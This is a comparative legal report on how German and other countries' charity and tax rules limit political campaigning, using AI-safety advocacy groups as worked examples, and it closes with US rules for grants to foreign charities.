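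For a donor who pays income tax at 42%, a €10,000 gift to a charity costs about €5,800 after tax relief, while the same gift to a campaign group without charitable status costs the full amount. According to *Allianzen #4* (2026), a newsletter from Allianz Rechtssicherheit für politische Willensbildung, an alliance that wants the law reformed, organisations without the status also lose access to public grants and cheap municipal rooms.

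The Fiscal Code of Germany's *Tax-privileged purposes*, in an older English translation, lists 25 public-benefit purposes in section 52, including amateur radio, model aircraft and carnival. The list now runs to number 27, which covers low-cost housing, according to the Bundesverband Deutscher Stiftungen, the association of German foundations. Parliament changed the purposes again in the Tax Amendment Act 2025, as KPMG's *Kompass Gemeinnützigkeit* (2026) notes. The government's plan for that act was to treat e-sports as a sport, like chess, from January 2026 (VIBSS's *E-Sport soll gemeinnützig werden*). Neither AI safety nor AI governance has a place on the list, but four of the purposes could cover some AI work:

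| Purpose | AI work it could cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Science and research | Testing models and publishing the results | A campaign for a law may have too little to do with science |
| Education | Courses and public lectures on AI risk | The charity can't use them to push its own demands |
| Consumer protection | Advice on chatbots, pressure for safer products | Some AI risks don't affect people as consumers |
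| The democratic state | A forum for debate on how parliament should govern AI | The charity must stay neutral |

Disaster control and accident prevention are also on the list. A group worried about AI catastrophes could try to use them, but it would have to persuade its tax office that the terms cover such catastrophes.

Each German state has an authority that can recognise a purpose not on the list if it benefits the public in a comparable way. An AI safety group could apply, but it is simpler to register for research or education and do the same work.

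### BUND and the Hamburg energy networks

In 2010 the Hamburg branch of BUND, an environmental charity, joined a campaign for the city to buy back its electricity, gas and district heating networks. BUND did most of the work, using its own staff and money. The campaign led to a referendum in 2013 and won it, and the city has owned all of the network company since 2014.

In 2011 a company had given BUND €1,000 for the campaign. The tax office demanded €300 from BUND to make up for the tax lost on the gift, arguing that a new owner wouldn't in itself help the environment and that organising the campaign was too political. Hamburg's tax court upheld the demand for a different reason: the €1,000 had stayed in a special bank account while BUND paid for the campaign from other accounts.

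The Bundesfinanzhof, Germany's highest tax court, overturned that judgment and sent the case back. In the Bundesfinanzhof's *Gemeinnützigkeitsrecht* (2017), the judges set three conditions for political work by a charity:

- It must stay within what the charity's purposes require and permit.
- The charity's views must be objective and well founded.
- The charity must be neutral between parties.

The judges also held that a measure counts as environmental protection if it aims to protect the environment, whether or not it succeeds. The law firm Esche (2017) read the judgment as a sign that the tax office's objection to the political activity hadn't convinced the court.

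According to DNR, an umbrella body for environmental groups, the court saw particular reason to let environmental charities act politically because government measures can protect the environment especially effectively. An AI charity with a consumer protection purpose could make the same argument for compulsory safety tests, since no individual customer can test a frontier model properly. The charity wouldn't have to prove that the tests would work.

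But DNR also notes that the tax authorities and the court expect direct influence on parties and the state to recede "far into the background". This favoured BUND, which in 2010 and 2011 spent most of its effort looking after natural areas and running children's groups and conservation projects. An AI charity with eight of its ten staff working on legislation would have little other work to cite.

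### Attac and political education

Attac campaigns on taxes, trade and financial markets. Between 2010 and 2012 it called for a wealth tax and a 30-hour week, opposed a tax agreement with Switzerland and helped organise symbolic occupations of banks. The statutes of the association behind it listed aims including education, research, environmental protection, democracy and solidarity. In 2014 the tax office refused the association charitable status for 2010 to 2012.

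A tax court in Hesse sided with Attac in 2016, reasoning that political education could include demonstrations, petitions and lobbying if they were part of a wider effort to inform people.

The Bundesfinanzhof's *Politische Betätigung und Gemeinnützigkeit* (2019) reversed this. The judges held that influencing political decisions and public opinion is not a charitable purpose in itself, and that a charity may do it only to serve a purpose listed in section 52. A charity that promotes education may make political demands only about education policy, and Attac's demands about taxes and working hours were unrelated to education policy.

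Political education can still deal with any subject, but the charity must approach it with "geistige Offenheit", or intellectual openness. The charity may propose solutions to current political problems, but it may not try to get them adopted by influencing politicians and public opinion. The judges said that an advertisement reminding politicians to keep their election promises in general can be educational, but one demanding that they keep a promise not to raise taxes is not.

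An AI charity could therefore run a course on the arguments for and against a pause, and its researchers could publish a proposal for licensing frontier models. If education was its only purpose, it couldn't organise a petition for the proposal. The English tribunal made a similar distinction in 2025, but an English charity can avoid the restriction more easily by relying on a broad purpose such as saving lives.

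The 2019 judgment did not decide whether the association was responsible for everything that people did in Attac's name. The Hesse court decided this against it, and the Bundesfinanzhof's *Gemeinnützigkeit und politische Betätigung* (2020) ended the case in the tax office's favour. Attac had complained that tax offices were singling out a few groups, but the judges replied that even if other groups had wrongly kept their charitable status, this gave Attac no right to it. They added that the state has no duty to subsidise associations, much as the US Supreme Court held in *Regan*.

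Attac filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in 2021. Its lawyer, Andreas Fisahn, argued that an intention to influence public opinion should not rule out charitable status, because freedom of association is too important in a democracy (Attac (2021)).

### Campact and other groups

Campact runs online campaigns on many political subjects. In 2019, after the first Attac judgment, a Berlin tax office withdrew Campact's charitable status because it had mainly campaigned and done too little political education. Campact has continued to operate, but donations to it are no longer tax-deductible. Groups like Campact are in a harder position than BUND because no single charitable purpose on the list covers everything they campaign for.

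The German parliament's research service reported that other campaign platforms had also lost their charitable status, probably because of the court's recent judgments, and had appealed (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2021).

The Attac judgment also affected groups that do much less campaigning. The Demokratisches Zentrum Ludwigsburg (DemoZ) is a cultural centre that hosts political discussions and opposes hostility towards minorities. Its tax office revoked its charitable status on the grounds that it lacked intellectual openness. According to GFF's *Charitable status and political involvement*, DemoZ took three years to regain the status, and the dispute ended without settling how political such a centre may be. GFF (the Society for Civil Rights), a legal organisation, supported DemoZ in the case.

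### The petition platform

The association innn.it, formerly the German arm of Change.org, runs Germany's largest petition platform. Its statutes for 2016 and 2017 listed only one purpose, the promotion of the democratic state. Users could start a petition on almost anything and address it to a government body or a private company. They started 8,894 petitions in 2017. Over the two years, staff closely supported 188 petitions that they considered relevant or likely to succeed.

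The tax office refused charitable status because some petitions were addressed to private bodies. It accepted that the platform's guides and training videos were educational, but this didn't help, because the statutes for those years didn't mention education. An AI group should therefore name every purpose it might later need in its statutes.

A Berlin-Brandenburg court ruled for the association in 2023. The Bundesfinanzhof's *Zur allgemeinen Förderung des demokratischen Staatswesens durch Bereitstellung einer Online-Plattform* (2024) set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The federal court agreed that a petition platform can promote the democratic state, and it rejected the tax office's narrow view of which petitions count. But it required that the petitions concern the exercise of state power, meaning a subject parliament could take up, and that the operator support them neutrally,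 without judging their content.

The lower court therefore has to find out how staff chose the 188 petitions. If they adopted some of the opinions as their own, or amplified the loudest ones, the platform wasn't neutral. The judges also told the lower court to consider whether isolated violations would be too minor for the association to lose its charitable status.

The judgment appeared in May 2025, according to PwC Deutschland's *Charitable promotion of democratic political system via online platform* (2025). A platform with this purpose could host a petition to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for an AI licensing law, and another against it. It couldn't host a call to boycott an AI company, because the judges gave boycotting a private business as an example of what falls outside the purpose. In England, by contrast, pressuring companies is the safer choice for a charity.

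The judgment does little to help an AI group that supports licensing, because promoting its own opinion would break the neutrality condition. The group would need to campaign under another charitable purpose.

### Statements outside a charity's purposes

In January 2022 the Finance Ministry changed its guidance to tax offices, which should now tolerate a charity occasionally commenting on current politics outside its own purposes. The ministry's example is a sports club that calls for climate protection or speaks out against racism.

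The same club could presumably sign an open letter about AI safety. The guidance is much less useful to a group that campaigns on AI all year, because it covers only occasional statements. It also binds only the tax authorities, so a court could take a stricter view.

### Reform promises and parliamentary questions

The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats that took office in 2021 promised to end the uncertainty the Bundesfinanzhof had caused. In 2024 it proposed a clause in a tax bill that would have written the tolerance for occasional political statements into the Fiscal Code. The coalition collapsed that November, and parliament passed the bill without the clause.

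On 24 February 2025, the day after the federal election, the conservative CDU/CSU put 551 questions to the outgoing government about the political neutrality of organisations with state funding. They came after large protests against the CDU/CSU for passing a motion on migration with votes from the far-right AfD. The questions covered Attac and Campact, among others, and asked about charitable status as well as public grants. The government replied that it saw no evidence that such organisations formed a "shadow structure". The questions didn't change the law, but the CDU/CSU has led the government since May 2025.

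That government has focused on simpler rules and higher tax thresholds. In August 2026 the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, withdrew separate tax plans for associations, which were unrelated to political activity, after heavy criticism (Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Klingbeil nimmt Steuerpläne für Vereine zurück* (2026)).

The main umbrella bodies for foundations, sport, culture and nature conservation are pressing parliament for a different change, which would protect boards that make a decision in good faith when the law is unclear (Bündnis für Gemeinnützigkeit's *Vorschläge zur Modernisierung des Gemeinnützigkeits- und Steuerrechts in der 21. Legislaturperiode* (2026)). Tax offices would judge the decision by what the board could have known at the time. If an AI charity's board had good reason to think that a campaign for licensing served consumer protection, a tax office couldn't punish it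 for the campaign years later. The proposal was still in parliament's lobby register in July (Lobbyregister's *Modernisierung des Gemeinnützigkeits- und Steuerrechts* (2026)).

In late 2026, charities therefore still have to follow the BUND and Attac judgments, with the 2022 guidance as the only official concession.

### The case for looser limits

GFF and the Rechtssicherheit alliance want the law to make clear that charities may pursue their purposes by political means. GFF published its own draft law in August 2021. Sebastian Unger, a law professor, concluded in a legal opinion commissioned by GFF that charities can be more politically active than the court assumed in the Attac judgment without losing their charitable status. He distinguishes between politics as a means, as in the BUND case, and politics as a purpose (GFF (2020)).

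Reformers also want a longer list of charitable purposes. The Allianz Rechtssicherheit für politische Willensbildung points out that the current list includes neither human rights nor social justice. Model aircraft flying is listed, but a group that defends people against discriminatory algorithms has to present itself as educational or find another listed purpose that fits.

The alliance says the basic definition of public benefit comes from rules made in 1931, and argues that it suits a civil society that serves the state without criticising it. The age of the wording doesn't prove much, since parliament has often extended the list of charitable purposes. GFF makes a stronger objection, that the phrase "intellectually open" is so vague that it gives tax offices hardly any guidance. DemoZ took three years to regain its charitable status and still did not learn what the phrase means.

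### The case for keeping or tightening them

Supporters of the present limits reply that a group without charitable status can say whatever it likes. Zimmermann (2021), in *Gemeinnützigkeitsrecht ist kein Eingriffsrecht*, argues that a group that loses the status only stops getting relief from taxes that everyone else pays, so the loss isn't a special burden and doesn't infringe its freedom of speech.

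The judges also worried about party funding. German parties have to disclose their donations, and donors can deduct gifts to them only up to a limit. Charities have no comparable duty to disclose. If a group could be charitable simply because it campaigned, a wealthy donor could pay for a campaign on AI law, deduct the gift and remain unknown to the public. The Finance Ministry similarly warned in the Attac case that donors could get around the limits on party donations.

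This is a good reason not to make politics a charitable purpose, but less clearly a reason to restrict a consumer charity that campaigns for safer AI, since donors can already deduct gifts to it. Disclosure rules for large gifts would address donor anonymity without limiting what the charity says.

Some politicians want to go further. The AfD has called for a parliamentary inquiry into the funding of associations, and a CSU member of parliament has said that taxpayers shouldn't support certain charities, according to the Rechtssicherheit alliance. Both seem aimed mostly at public money, which many AI groups don't receive. But a tax office can review a group's charitable status even if all its money comes from private donors.

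### The five activities in Germany

Suppose the example group moved to Berlin and its statutes named research, education and consumer protection. The rules would apply to its work as follows:

| Activity | Can the charity do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research on AI safety | Yes | It advances science |
| Report recommending licences for frontier models | Yes, if the research is open-minded | Charities may propose solutions to political problems |
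| Asking members of the Bundestag to vote for a named AI bill | Yes, if the bill protects consumers and other work predominates | Politics may serve a purpose on the list |
| Public campaign for a pause | Only with considerable risk | A pause is hard to connect to the group's purposes |
| Backing candidates | No | Charities must be neutral between parties |

The group should choose a bill that fits its purpose. A law that made companies test chatbots before selling them would clearly protect consumers, but a law on the military use of AI would not, however dangerous the group thought the technology was. The group would need a different purpose to campaign for that law.

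The pause campaign is even harder to justify as charitable. The group couldn't rely on education as its purpose, because a pause isn't education policy. Research might be an even weaker basis, since a tax office could reasonably ask how stopping a field of research advances science. Consumer protection would be the best argument, but supporters of a pause worry most about a catastrophe that would also kill people who had never used an AI product. A group that mainly wanted a pause would be safer without charitable status.

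The group would have no fixed spending limit to rely on, unlike an American charity that has made the 501(h) election. If it spent 10% of its budget on the chatbot bill and the rest on research and consumer advice, it would have a good case that its political work was secondary. If it spent 50% on the bill, the outcome would be uncertain, even if every euro served consumer protection.

### Two German AI charities

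COAI Research is a charitable company in Nuremberg that works on AI alignment, safety evaluation, governance and public engagement. Its *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development* tells donors that their gifts are fully deductible. The company's fundraising goal for 2026 is €210,000, enough for two doctoral researchers and a year's running costs. Most of this would pay for research, which is the easiest kind of AI work to defend as charitable. COAI Research could recommend AI laws based on its findings without much risk, but it would have to be more careful if it started asking the public to lobby for them.

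AlgorithmWatch, a charitable company in Berlin, does much more advocacy. It investigates how companies and public authorities use algorithms to make decisions about people, and it pressed the European Union for stricter rules in the AI Act, including a ban on biometric surveillance in public places. Like BUND's nature conservation in Hamburg, its investigations are work beyond campaigning. If a tax office ever challenged it, the main question would still be whether each of its demands serves a purpose on the list.

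A group that wants to campaign without these limits can register as an ordinary association without the tax status. Supporters of the Hamburg energy campaign founded a separate association of this kind in 2012 to prepare for the referendum. Such an association has to raise its own money, because section 58 generally lets a German charity pass funds only to another charity or a public body. A German foundation wanting a study of AI accidents would therefore normally have to commission it as part of its own work or give the grant to a charity.

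## How do other countries draw the line?

A Canadian or Australian charity may spend its whole budget campaigning for AI laws, provided the campaign serves a charitable purpose and stays out of party politics. New Zealand's courts judge each cause separately, and Irish law requires a political campaign to relate directly to the charity's purposes. Dutch and Belgian nonprofit rules contain very little about lobbying.

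### Canada's 10% rule

Until 2018, Canada's Income Tax Act required charities to devote "substantially all" of their resources to charitable activities, but allowed some nonpartisan political activities if they were secondary to the charitable work. The Canada Revenue Agency, which registers charities, took "substantially all" to mean at least 90%, which left up to 10% for political activities. A charity that exceeded this limit could lose its registration.

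In *Canada Without Poverty v. AG Canada* (2018), Justice Morgan of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice described how the Canada Revenue Agency applied its 10% limit on political activities. The agency treated submissions to legislators and officials as charitable if they were connected to the charity's purpose, so only messages to the public counted toward the limit. A Canadian AI group with a budget of C$3 million could have briefed ministers on a bill all year, but could have spent only C$300,000 on persuading the public to support it. The American 501(h) limit for a group with a budget of US$3 million is also $300,000, but that includes direct lobbying of legislators.

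In 2012 Canada's Conservative government gave the Canada Revenue Agency extra money to audit charities' political activities. The agency planned about 60 audits, which the law firm BLG (2018) calls controversial. One of the audited charities, Canada Without Poverty, tried to relieve poverty mainly by changing policy and public attitudes. It held policy summits, taught an online course on human rights and campaigned for federal action on the causes of poverty. In January 2015 the auditors concluded that nearly all of its work was political.

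The auditors also objected to some of the charity's internal communications. Morgan thought this was circular, because a charity might use up part of its 10% working out what counted toward it.

Canada Without Poverty argued in court that the limit violated its freedom of expression. The government replied that charitable status is a subsidy, and that the right to speak doesn't include a right to public money for speaking. The same argument had succeeded in the United States in *Regan*. Morgan rejected it, holding that a government that chooses to provide a platform for speech must do so constitutionally. He found that the government had offered no purpose for the limit other than limiting political speech.

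In July 2018 Morgan ordered the agency to stop enforcing the 10% rule. He also struck down the requirement that political activities be secondary, but kept the ban on partisan activity, which the charity hadn't challenged.

The judgment is a weak precedent for charities elsewhere. The Canadian Bar Association's *Does Canada's Registered Charity Regime Withstand Charter Scrutiny* finds that Morgan's reasoning differed significantly from what both sides had argued and from the usual legal framework for free-speech claims. Parliament changed the law five months later, so no higher court had to decide whether he was right.

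### What a Canadian charity may do now

Under the Canada Revenue Agency's *Public policy dialogue and development activities by charities* (2019), a charity may devote all its resources to influencing laws and policies, in Canada or abroad, if this furthers its stated charitable purpose. It can lobby politicians directly or ask the public to write to them. Parliament removed the old limits in a law that received royal assent on December 13, 2018, according to the agency. A government-appointed panel had recommended such a change in 2017.

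A charity still can't list changing the law as a purpose in its founding documents, even if all its work is aimed at doing so. An AI group therefore couldn't register "to secure a statutory pause in AI development". But the agency's list of recognised purposes includes protecting human life, so the group could register for that and then spend all its money campaigning for a pause. It would have to keep records, such as emails or board motions, showing how the campaign served its purpose. It would also have to show that the campaign benefited the public, and to base its opinions on research or evidence.

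An English charity couldn't copy this arrangement, because political activity can't be its continuing and sole activity.

The ban on partisan activity is strict and covers hidden motives. A charity breaks it if the minutes show that the directors chose to campaign for AI licensing in one constituency to help defeat a candidate who opposes licensing, even if the charity's leaflets never mention the candidate.

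A charity may publish every party's answers to a questionnaire about AI, but it can't put green ticks beside the answers it likes and red crosses beside the others. It may also report how all members of Parliament voted on an AI bill, as long as it doesn't single out one party's votes.

### Australia: public debate as a public benefit

Aid/Watch, an Australian group, researched foreign aid and campaigned to make it more effective. The Commissioner of Taxation withdrew its charitable status in 2006, and the Federal Court agreed in 2009 that its main purpose was to influence the government. The High Court of Australia restored its status by five votes to two in *Aid/Watch Incorporated v Commissioner of Taxation* (2010) and held that Australia has no general rule against charities having political purposes.

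The Australian majority held that the debate itself benefits the public, which avoided the English problem of judging whether a new law would. Australia's constitution provides for elected governments and lets voters decide on amendments, so it depends on people arguing about what the law should be. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Aid/Watch was right about foreign aid.

That ruling covered debate about relieving poverty, which was already a charitable purpose, and left other subjects open. Australia's *Charities Act 2013* went further by making it a charitable purpose in its own right to promote or oppose a change in law, policy or practice, in Australia or overseas. A change that a group promotes must further another purpose on the Act's list. The group doesn't itself have to qualify under that other purpose, according to *Charity advocacy*, guidance from the Australian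 Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC), which registers charities.

In Australia, a group founded only to win a statutory pause in AI development would have a case for charitable status and could state that aim openly. It would have to show that a pause would further a charitable purpose listed in the law, such as the safety of the Australian public. A charity that already has another purpose, such as education, can campaign to further that purpose without also registering the purpose of changing the law (ACNC, 2024).

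Australian charities can't have a purpose of promoting unlawful activity or of promoting or opposing a party or candidate. The regulator looks for a pattern of behaviour. In one of its examples, a domestic violence charity joins a rally where police arrest some of its volunteers, and the regulator concludes that the charity probably has no unlawful purpose. The same would probably be true of a charity whose volunteers were arrested at one protest outside an AI company, but not of one that regularly organised illegal blockades.

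Australian charities may also compare, criticise and rank the parties' policies, which gives them more freedom during elections than Canadian charities have. They must still follow electoral law, and those that spend above a threshold must report their spending to the Australian Electoral Commission, according to the ACNC's *Charities and federal election*.

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, devotes about 80% of its effort to AI safety. It briefs ministers and officials, and its chief executive has testified to the Senate. According to Good Ancestors' *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, tens of thousands of Australians used an AI safety scorecard to look up candidates' policies. A Canadian charity couldn't publish a scorecard that marked candidates as good or bad on AI, and an American charity would take a serious risk by publishing one.

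The main difficulty in Australia is raising money, because a registered charity can't automatically offer its donors a tax deduction. It needs a separate endorsement as a "deductible gift recipient", a status with its own list of eligible categories. Good Ancestors says the country's charity laws make work like its own hard to fund, and has pressed for tax deductions to cover gifts for reducing catastrophic risks. It reports that government reviews have made recommendations on this.

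### New Zealand: judging each cause

New Zealand's Charities Commission refused to register Greenpeace in 2010, partly because its objects included promoting disarmament and new legislation. The Supreme Court of New Zealand, by three to two, abandoned the rule that political purposes can never be charitable in *Re Greenpeace of New Zealand Incorporated* (2014).

The majority did not go nearly as far as the Australian position. In a passage quoted in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Attorney-General v Family First New Zealand* (2022), it warned that the advancement of causes will "often, perhaps most often, be non-charitable", because a court often can't tell whether the views promoted benefit the public. A court has to consider a group's goal, the means it proposes and the way it argues. The goal must also resemble something courts have already accepted as charitable. The majority suggested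 that campaigns for human rights or environmental protection might qualify.

This test would be hard to meet for a group that wants an international treaty to pause AI. The closest comparison is probably nuclear disarmament, which is much less controversial than a pause in AI development. The Court of Appeal had accepted disarmament as charitable because nobody in New Zealand seriously disputed its value, but the Supreme Court held that this was the wrong approach. That decision didn't ultimately keep Greenpeace off the register, though. Charities Services' *Regulatory updates* records that the High Court decided in August 2020 that Greenpeace qualified.

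Family First, which promotes marriage between men and women and what it calls the natural family, was less successful. It began in 2006 as Family First Lobby, dropped "Lobby" from its name later that year and registered as a charity in 2007. The Charities Registration Board twice decided to deregister it, and in 2022 the Supreme Court of New Zealand agreed with the Board. Family First couldn't qualify as educational because its work lacked balance, according to *Supreme Court decision provides welcome clarity to charities law*. The court also found its purposes discriminatory and saw no clear public benefit in them.

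Even without that finding, Family First would have lost because it campaigned on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia and prostitution. The judges considered these political issues separate from its support for families. An AI safety charity that also campaigned on copyright and data centre taxes could have the same problem, unless those campaigns were minor or charitable in themselves.

In a third case, an advocacy group passed the test. The Board had refused to register the Better Public Media Trust, which campaigns for public broadcasting. In November 2023 the Court of Appeal unanimously held that this advocacy was charitable, according to the Charities Registration Board's *Better Public Media Trust v Attorney-General (Court of Appeal)*. The judges saw more evidence of the trust's recent work than the lower court had. An AI group would similarly benefit from a record of careful public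 work before it applied.

### Ireland's exclusion of political causes

Ireland's Charities Act 2009 denies charitable status to any body that promotes a political party or candidate, or a political cause that does not relate directly to the body's charitable purposes. The Charities Regulator decides who can register, and the tax authority decides separately on tax relief.

The Project Arts Centre in Dublin displayed a mural calling for the repeal of Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. In April 2018, a month before the referendum on the ban, the regulator told the centre that the mural was political activity that broke the Act. The centre painted over it to avoid losing its charitable status.

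The mural cost the centre very little, so the amount of campaigning wasn't the problem. An Irish arts charity that put up a mural calling for an AI pause would probably get the same answer. A charity set up to prevent accidents caused by technology would have a much better case, because the pause would relate directly to its purpose.

### Dutch public-benefit status

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, grants a status called ANBI to organisations that devote at least 90% of their work to the public benefit. The other 10% can serve private interests and other aims. A campaign that serves the public benefit counts toward the 90%, so the rule works quite differently from Canada's old 10% rule. The law lists broad categories of public benefit, including education, science and human rights, and sets no separate limit on lobbying.

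PauseAI Global is registered in the Netherlands as a public benefit organisation (ANBI), although its aim of winning an international treaty would prevent it from being a charity in England. PauseAI says Dutch donors get full tax relief on their gifts.

ANBI status doesn't prove that Dutch officials have examined and approved PauseAI's campaign. The Belastingdienst can review an ANBI later, and might ask how a treaty fits one of the listed categories. But Dutch law is unusually permissive about party politics, and several political parties are ANBIs themselves, so a treaty campaign is unlikely to disqualify an organisation merely because it is political.

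### Belgium's international associations

Groups that want to influence EU law often set up in Brussels as an international nonprofit association (AISBL, from the French initials). An AISBL must have a nonprofit purpose that is useful internationally. Its founders apply to the federal justice ministry, and it gains legal personality by royal decree.

Belgian association law doesn't limit how much an AISBL may lobby. European political parties commonly used the form before the EU created a legal status for them. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, is an AISBL that pressed for stricter limits on surveillance in the EU's AI Act. It could work on a single EU law for years without having to prove that the work was secondary to another purpose.

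However, the AISBL legal form doesn't bring tax relief for donors. Belgians get relief only for gifts to organisations that the state has approved, as PauseAI tells its supporters. A group that wants small gifts from the Belgian public has more reason to seek approval than one funded by foundation grants, which may not need it. To be approved, a group would have to fit one of the approved categories.

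### France and Switzerland

Anyone in France can form an association to campaign for an AI law, but donors get tax relief only if the association is "of general interest" and has a qualifying character, such as scientific, educational or humanitarian. An individual can then subtract 66% of a gift from their income tax bill, within an annual limit, so a €1,000 gift to an AI research charity costs the donor €340.

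French associations issue their own tax receipts to donors and can be fined for issuing them without the right to do so, but they can ask the tax office for a ruling in advance. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against algorithmic video surveillance, can't offer its donors tax relief. "Public utility" status, which is closed to primarily political organisations, is a separate and more prestigious recognition that requires a government decree.

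Swiss law lets people form associations for political purposes, but the tax office of each canton (regional government) decides whether they are exempt from tax. It checks whether an organisation serves the general interest without seeking advantages for its members. A political aim doesn't qualify, though a charity may use political means to serve another aim. AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich association that works with its German namesake, campaigns for better protection against discrimination by algorithms. It can present that campaign as protecting people from unfair treatment, whereas an association formed to win one referendum on AI would find it harder to claim a wider aim.

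Referendums make this distinction important in Switzerland. Many Swiss charities campaigned before a 2020 vote on making companies liable for abuses abroad. Ruedi Noser, a member of the upper house, asked for a review of politically active charities' tax exemptions, but parliament didn't change the rule.

### The five activities in seven countries

The table applies each country's rules to the example group. In this example, the American group has made the 501(h) election, and the Belgian group is an AISBL, whose donors get no tax relief. The other groups have charitable status. "Limited" covers spending caps and conditions on how or why a group may act.

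| Country | Technical research | Report on licensing | Lobbying for a named AI bill | Public campaign for a pause | Backing candidates | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed | Allowed | Limited | Limited | Forbidden | Internal Revenue Code, sections 501(c)(3) and 501(h) |
| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | Allowed | Allowed | Limited | Limited | Forbidden | Charities Act 2011 and court decisions |
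| Germany | Allowed | Allowed | Limited | Limited | Forbidden | Fiscal Code, sections 51 to 68 |
| Canada | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Income Tax Act, as amended in 2018 |
| Australia | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Charities Act 2013, sections 11 and 12 |
| Netherlands | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Limited | General Tax Act, section 5b |
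| Belgium | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Limited | Companies and Associations Code; election law |

The Canadian and Australian entries are based on the assumption that the bill and the pause would further a charitable purpose. The Dutch entries are less certain because they rest mainly on the absence of a specific limit and on PauseAI's status.

Countries differ most in how much they let a charity lobby. Suppose the group spends $1.8 million of its $3 million on direct lobbying for an AI bill in one year. In the United States it would owe $375,000 in tax, and $1.8 million is the most it could spend on lobbying over four years without losing its exemption. In Germany it would probably lose its charitable status, because most of its work would be political. An English charity could justify spending this much for a limited time, and a Canadian or Australian charity could spend it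 every year.

The Charity Commission has found that some English charities are overly cautious and censor their own campaigns, so they may not be using all the freedom they have. A numerical limit like the American one is stricter, but a small charity can check without a lawyer whether it complies.

Countries also differ on whether a charity may exist to change the law. Australia allows this if the change would further another charitable purpose. Canada allows the same campaign but requires the founding documents to state the underlying purpose. England and the United States deny charitable status to a group whose real aim could be achieved only by legislation, however its documents are worded. A campaign to pause AI development could therefore get charitable status most easily in Australia, but its donors might still get no tax deduction.

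Five of the seven countries forbid charities to back candidates. Dutch tax law has no comparable ban, though a group that worked mainly for one candidate might struggle to show that 90% of its work served the public. Belgian election law lets only individuals give money to parties and candidates, so an AISBL could praise a candidate who supported AI regulation but couldn't donate to the campaign.

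## How does charitable money cross borders?

Charitable status granted in one country usually isn't recognized in another, so a donor who gives directly to an AI group abroad generally gets no tax relief. A foundation can usually make a grant abroad, but it has to show that the money will serve purposes its own country accepts as charitable.

### Equivalency determinations

An American private foundation can fund a foreign group as easily as it can fund an American charity if the IRS has recognised the group as a public charity. But according to *Furthering Unrestricted Grantmaking Across Borders* (Lackritz-Peltier, 2025), this recognition has little value to a group with minimal American income, and it brings annual reporting duties. Grants to foreign governments for charitable purposes are also simple, so a foundation could, for example, fund research at the UK's AI Security Institute,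 a government body.

For most other foreign groups, the foundation chooses between an equivalency determination and expenditure responsibility. An equivalency determination is a documented finding that the group would qualify as a public charity if it were American. The IRS expects it to come from a lawyer, a certified public accountant or an enrolled agent (a tax adviser licensed to deal with the IRS). Any of these can be an employee of the foundation.

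Many funders use NGOsource, a service run by the American nonprofit TechSoup. NGOsource's *Equivalency Determination* (2023) tells foreign groups to prepare their governing documents in English and financial information for the last five years. A free machine translation is acceptable if it is understandable, and a new group can estimate its future income.

The adviser then applies American charity law to the group. Under the IRS guidelines in Tax Notes' *Guidelines Issued on Equivalency Determinations for Public Charity Status* (2017), the written advice should confirm, among other things, that the group:

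- has charitable purposes
- distributes no profits to owners
- would leave its assets to charity or a government if it closed
- does no more than an insubstantial amount of lobbying
- stays out of election campaigns

The lobbying condition uses the vague American test from 1934. A Canadian or Australian charity that spends its whole budget campaigning for AI laws would fail this test, even though its own country allows such spending. An English charity that has just spent a year campaigning on one bill might also fail.

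Most groups also have to pass a "public support" test, which covers their income over five years. Normally at least a third must come from the public. Gifts from one donor count toward that third only up to 2% of the group's total support, but grants from governments and publicly supported charities count in full.

Suppose a Brussels AI institute raised $10 million over five years, with $8 million from one private foundation and $2 million from small donors. Its public support would be $2.2 million, or 22%. It could still qualify, because a group with at least 10% can rely on other evidence, such as active fundraising and a representative board. If the foundation had given $9.5 million and small donors $500,000, public support would be only 7%, and the institute would not qualify.

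Lackritz-Peltier, who used to run NGOsource, points out that no other country applies this test to charities. A foreign group with one generous funder therefore has no reason under its own country's law to look for others. A group run entirely by volunteers, with no income, scores 0%. She proposes waiving the test for groups that American donors don't control.

A group's legal form can also be an obstacle. According to Lackritz-Peltier, some countries, including Germany, let founders of a nonprofit company recover their initial capital if the company closes, which typically rules out an equivalency determination. This could affect German AI charities that are companies, such as COAI Research and AlgorithmWatch. German tax law allows the repayment but doesn't require it, so a company that wants American grants could rule it out in its articles of association.

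### Expenditure responsibility

A foundation can instead treat the grant as a restricted project and follow the money until the group has spent it. IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes the process:

1. The foundation looks into the group's history, managers and practices before making the grant.
2. An officer of the group signs an agreement to use the money only for the agreed purpose, keep records and repay anything misspent. The agreement must forbid lobbying and electioneering with the grant.
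3. The group reports each year on its spending and progress.
4. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its annual return, Form 990-PF.

Under the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, certain restrictions can follow the wording of foreign law if a lawyer's opinion or an affidavit confirms that they have the same effect.

Paperwork mistakes can make the grant taxable. In one case, a foundation left a grant off its annual return, and the IRS ruled the grant taxable even though the foundation added it in an amended return after the deadline. But if the group misuses the money, the foundation can avoid the tax by taking reasonable steps to recover it and suspending further payments.

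The table compares the two processes. The fees come from National Philanthropic Trust's *Specialized Grantmaking Services* (2022) and apply to donor-advised funds of up to $5 million.

| | Equivalency determination | Expenditure responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A lawyer, accountant or enrolled agent | An officer of the foreign group |
| What the group supplies | Governing documents, a description of its work and usually five years of income data | Background information, a budget and regular reports |
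| What the grant can pay for | The group's work as a whole | An agreed charitable purpose, without lobbying |
| Time | About ten weeks for a new determination | Varies with the grant |
| Fee | $1,750 for all grants while the determination is valid | $1,750, and half that for another grant to the same group within 12 months |

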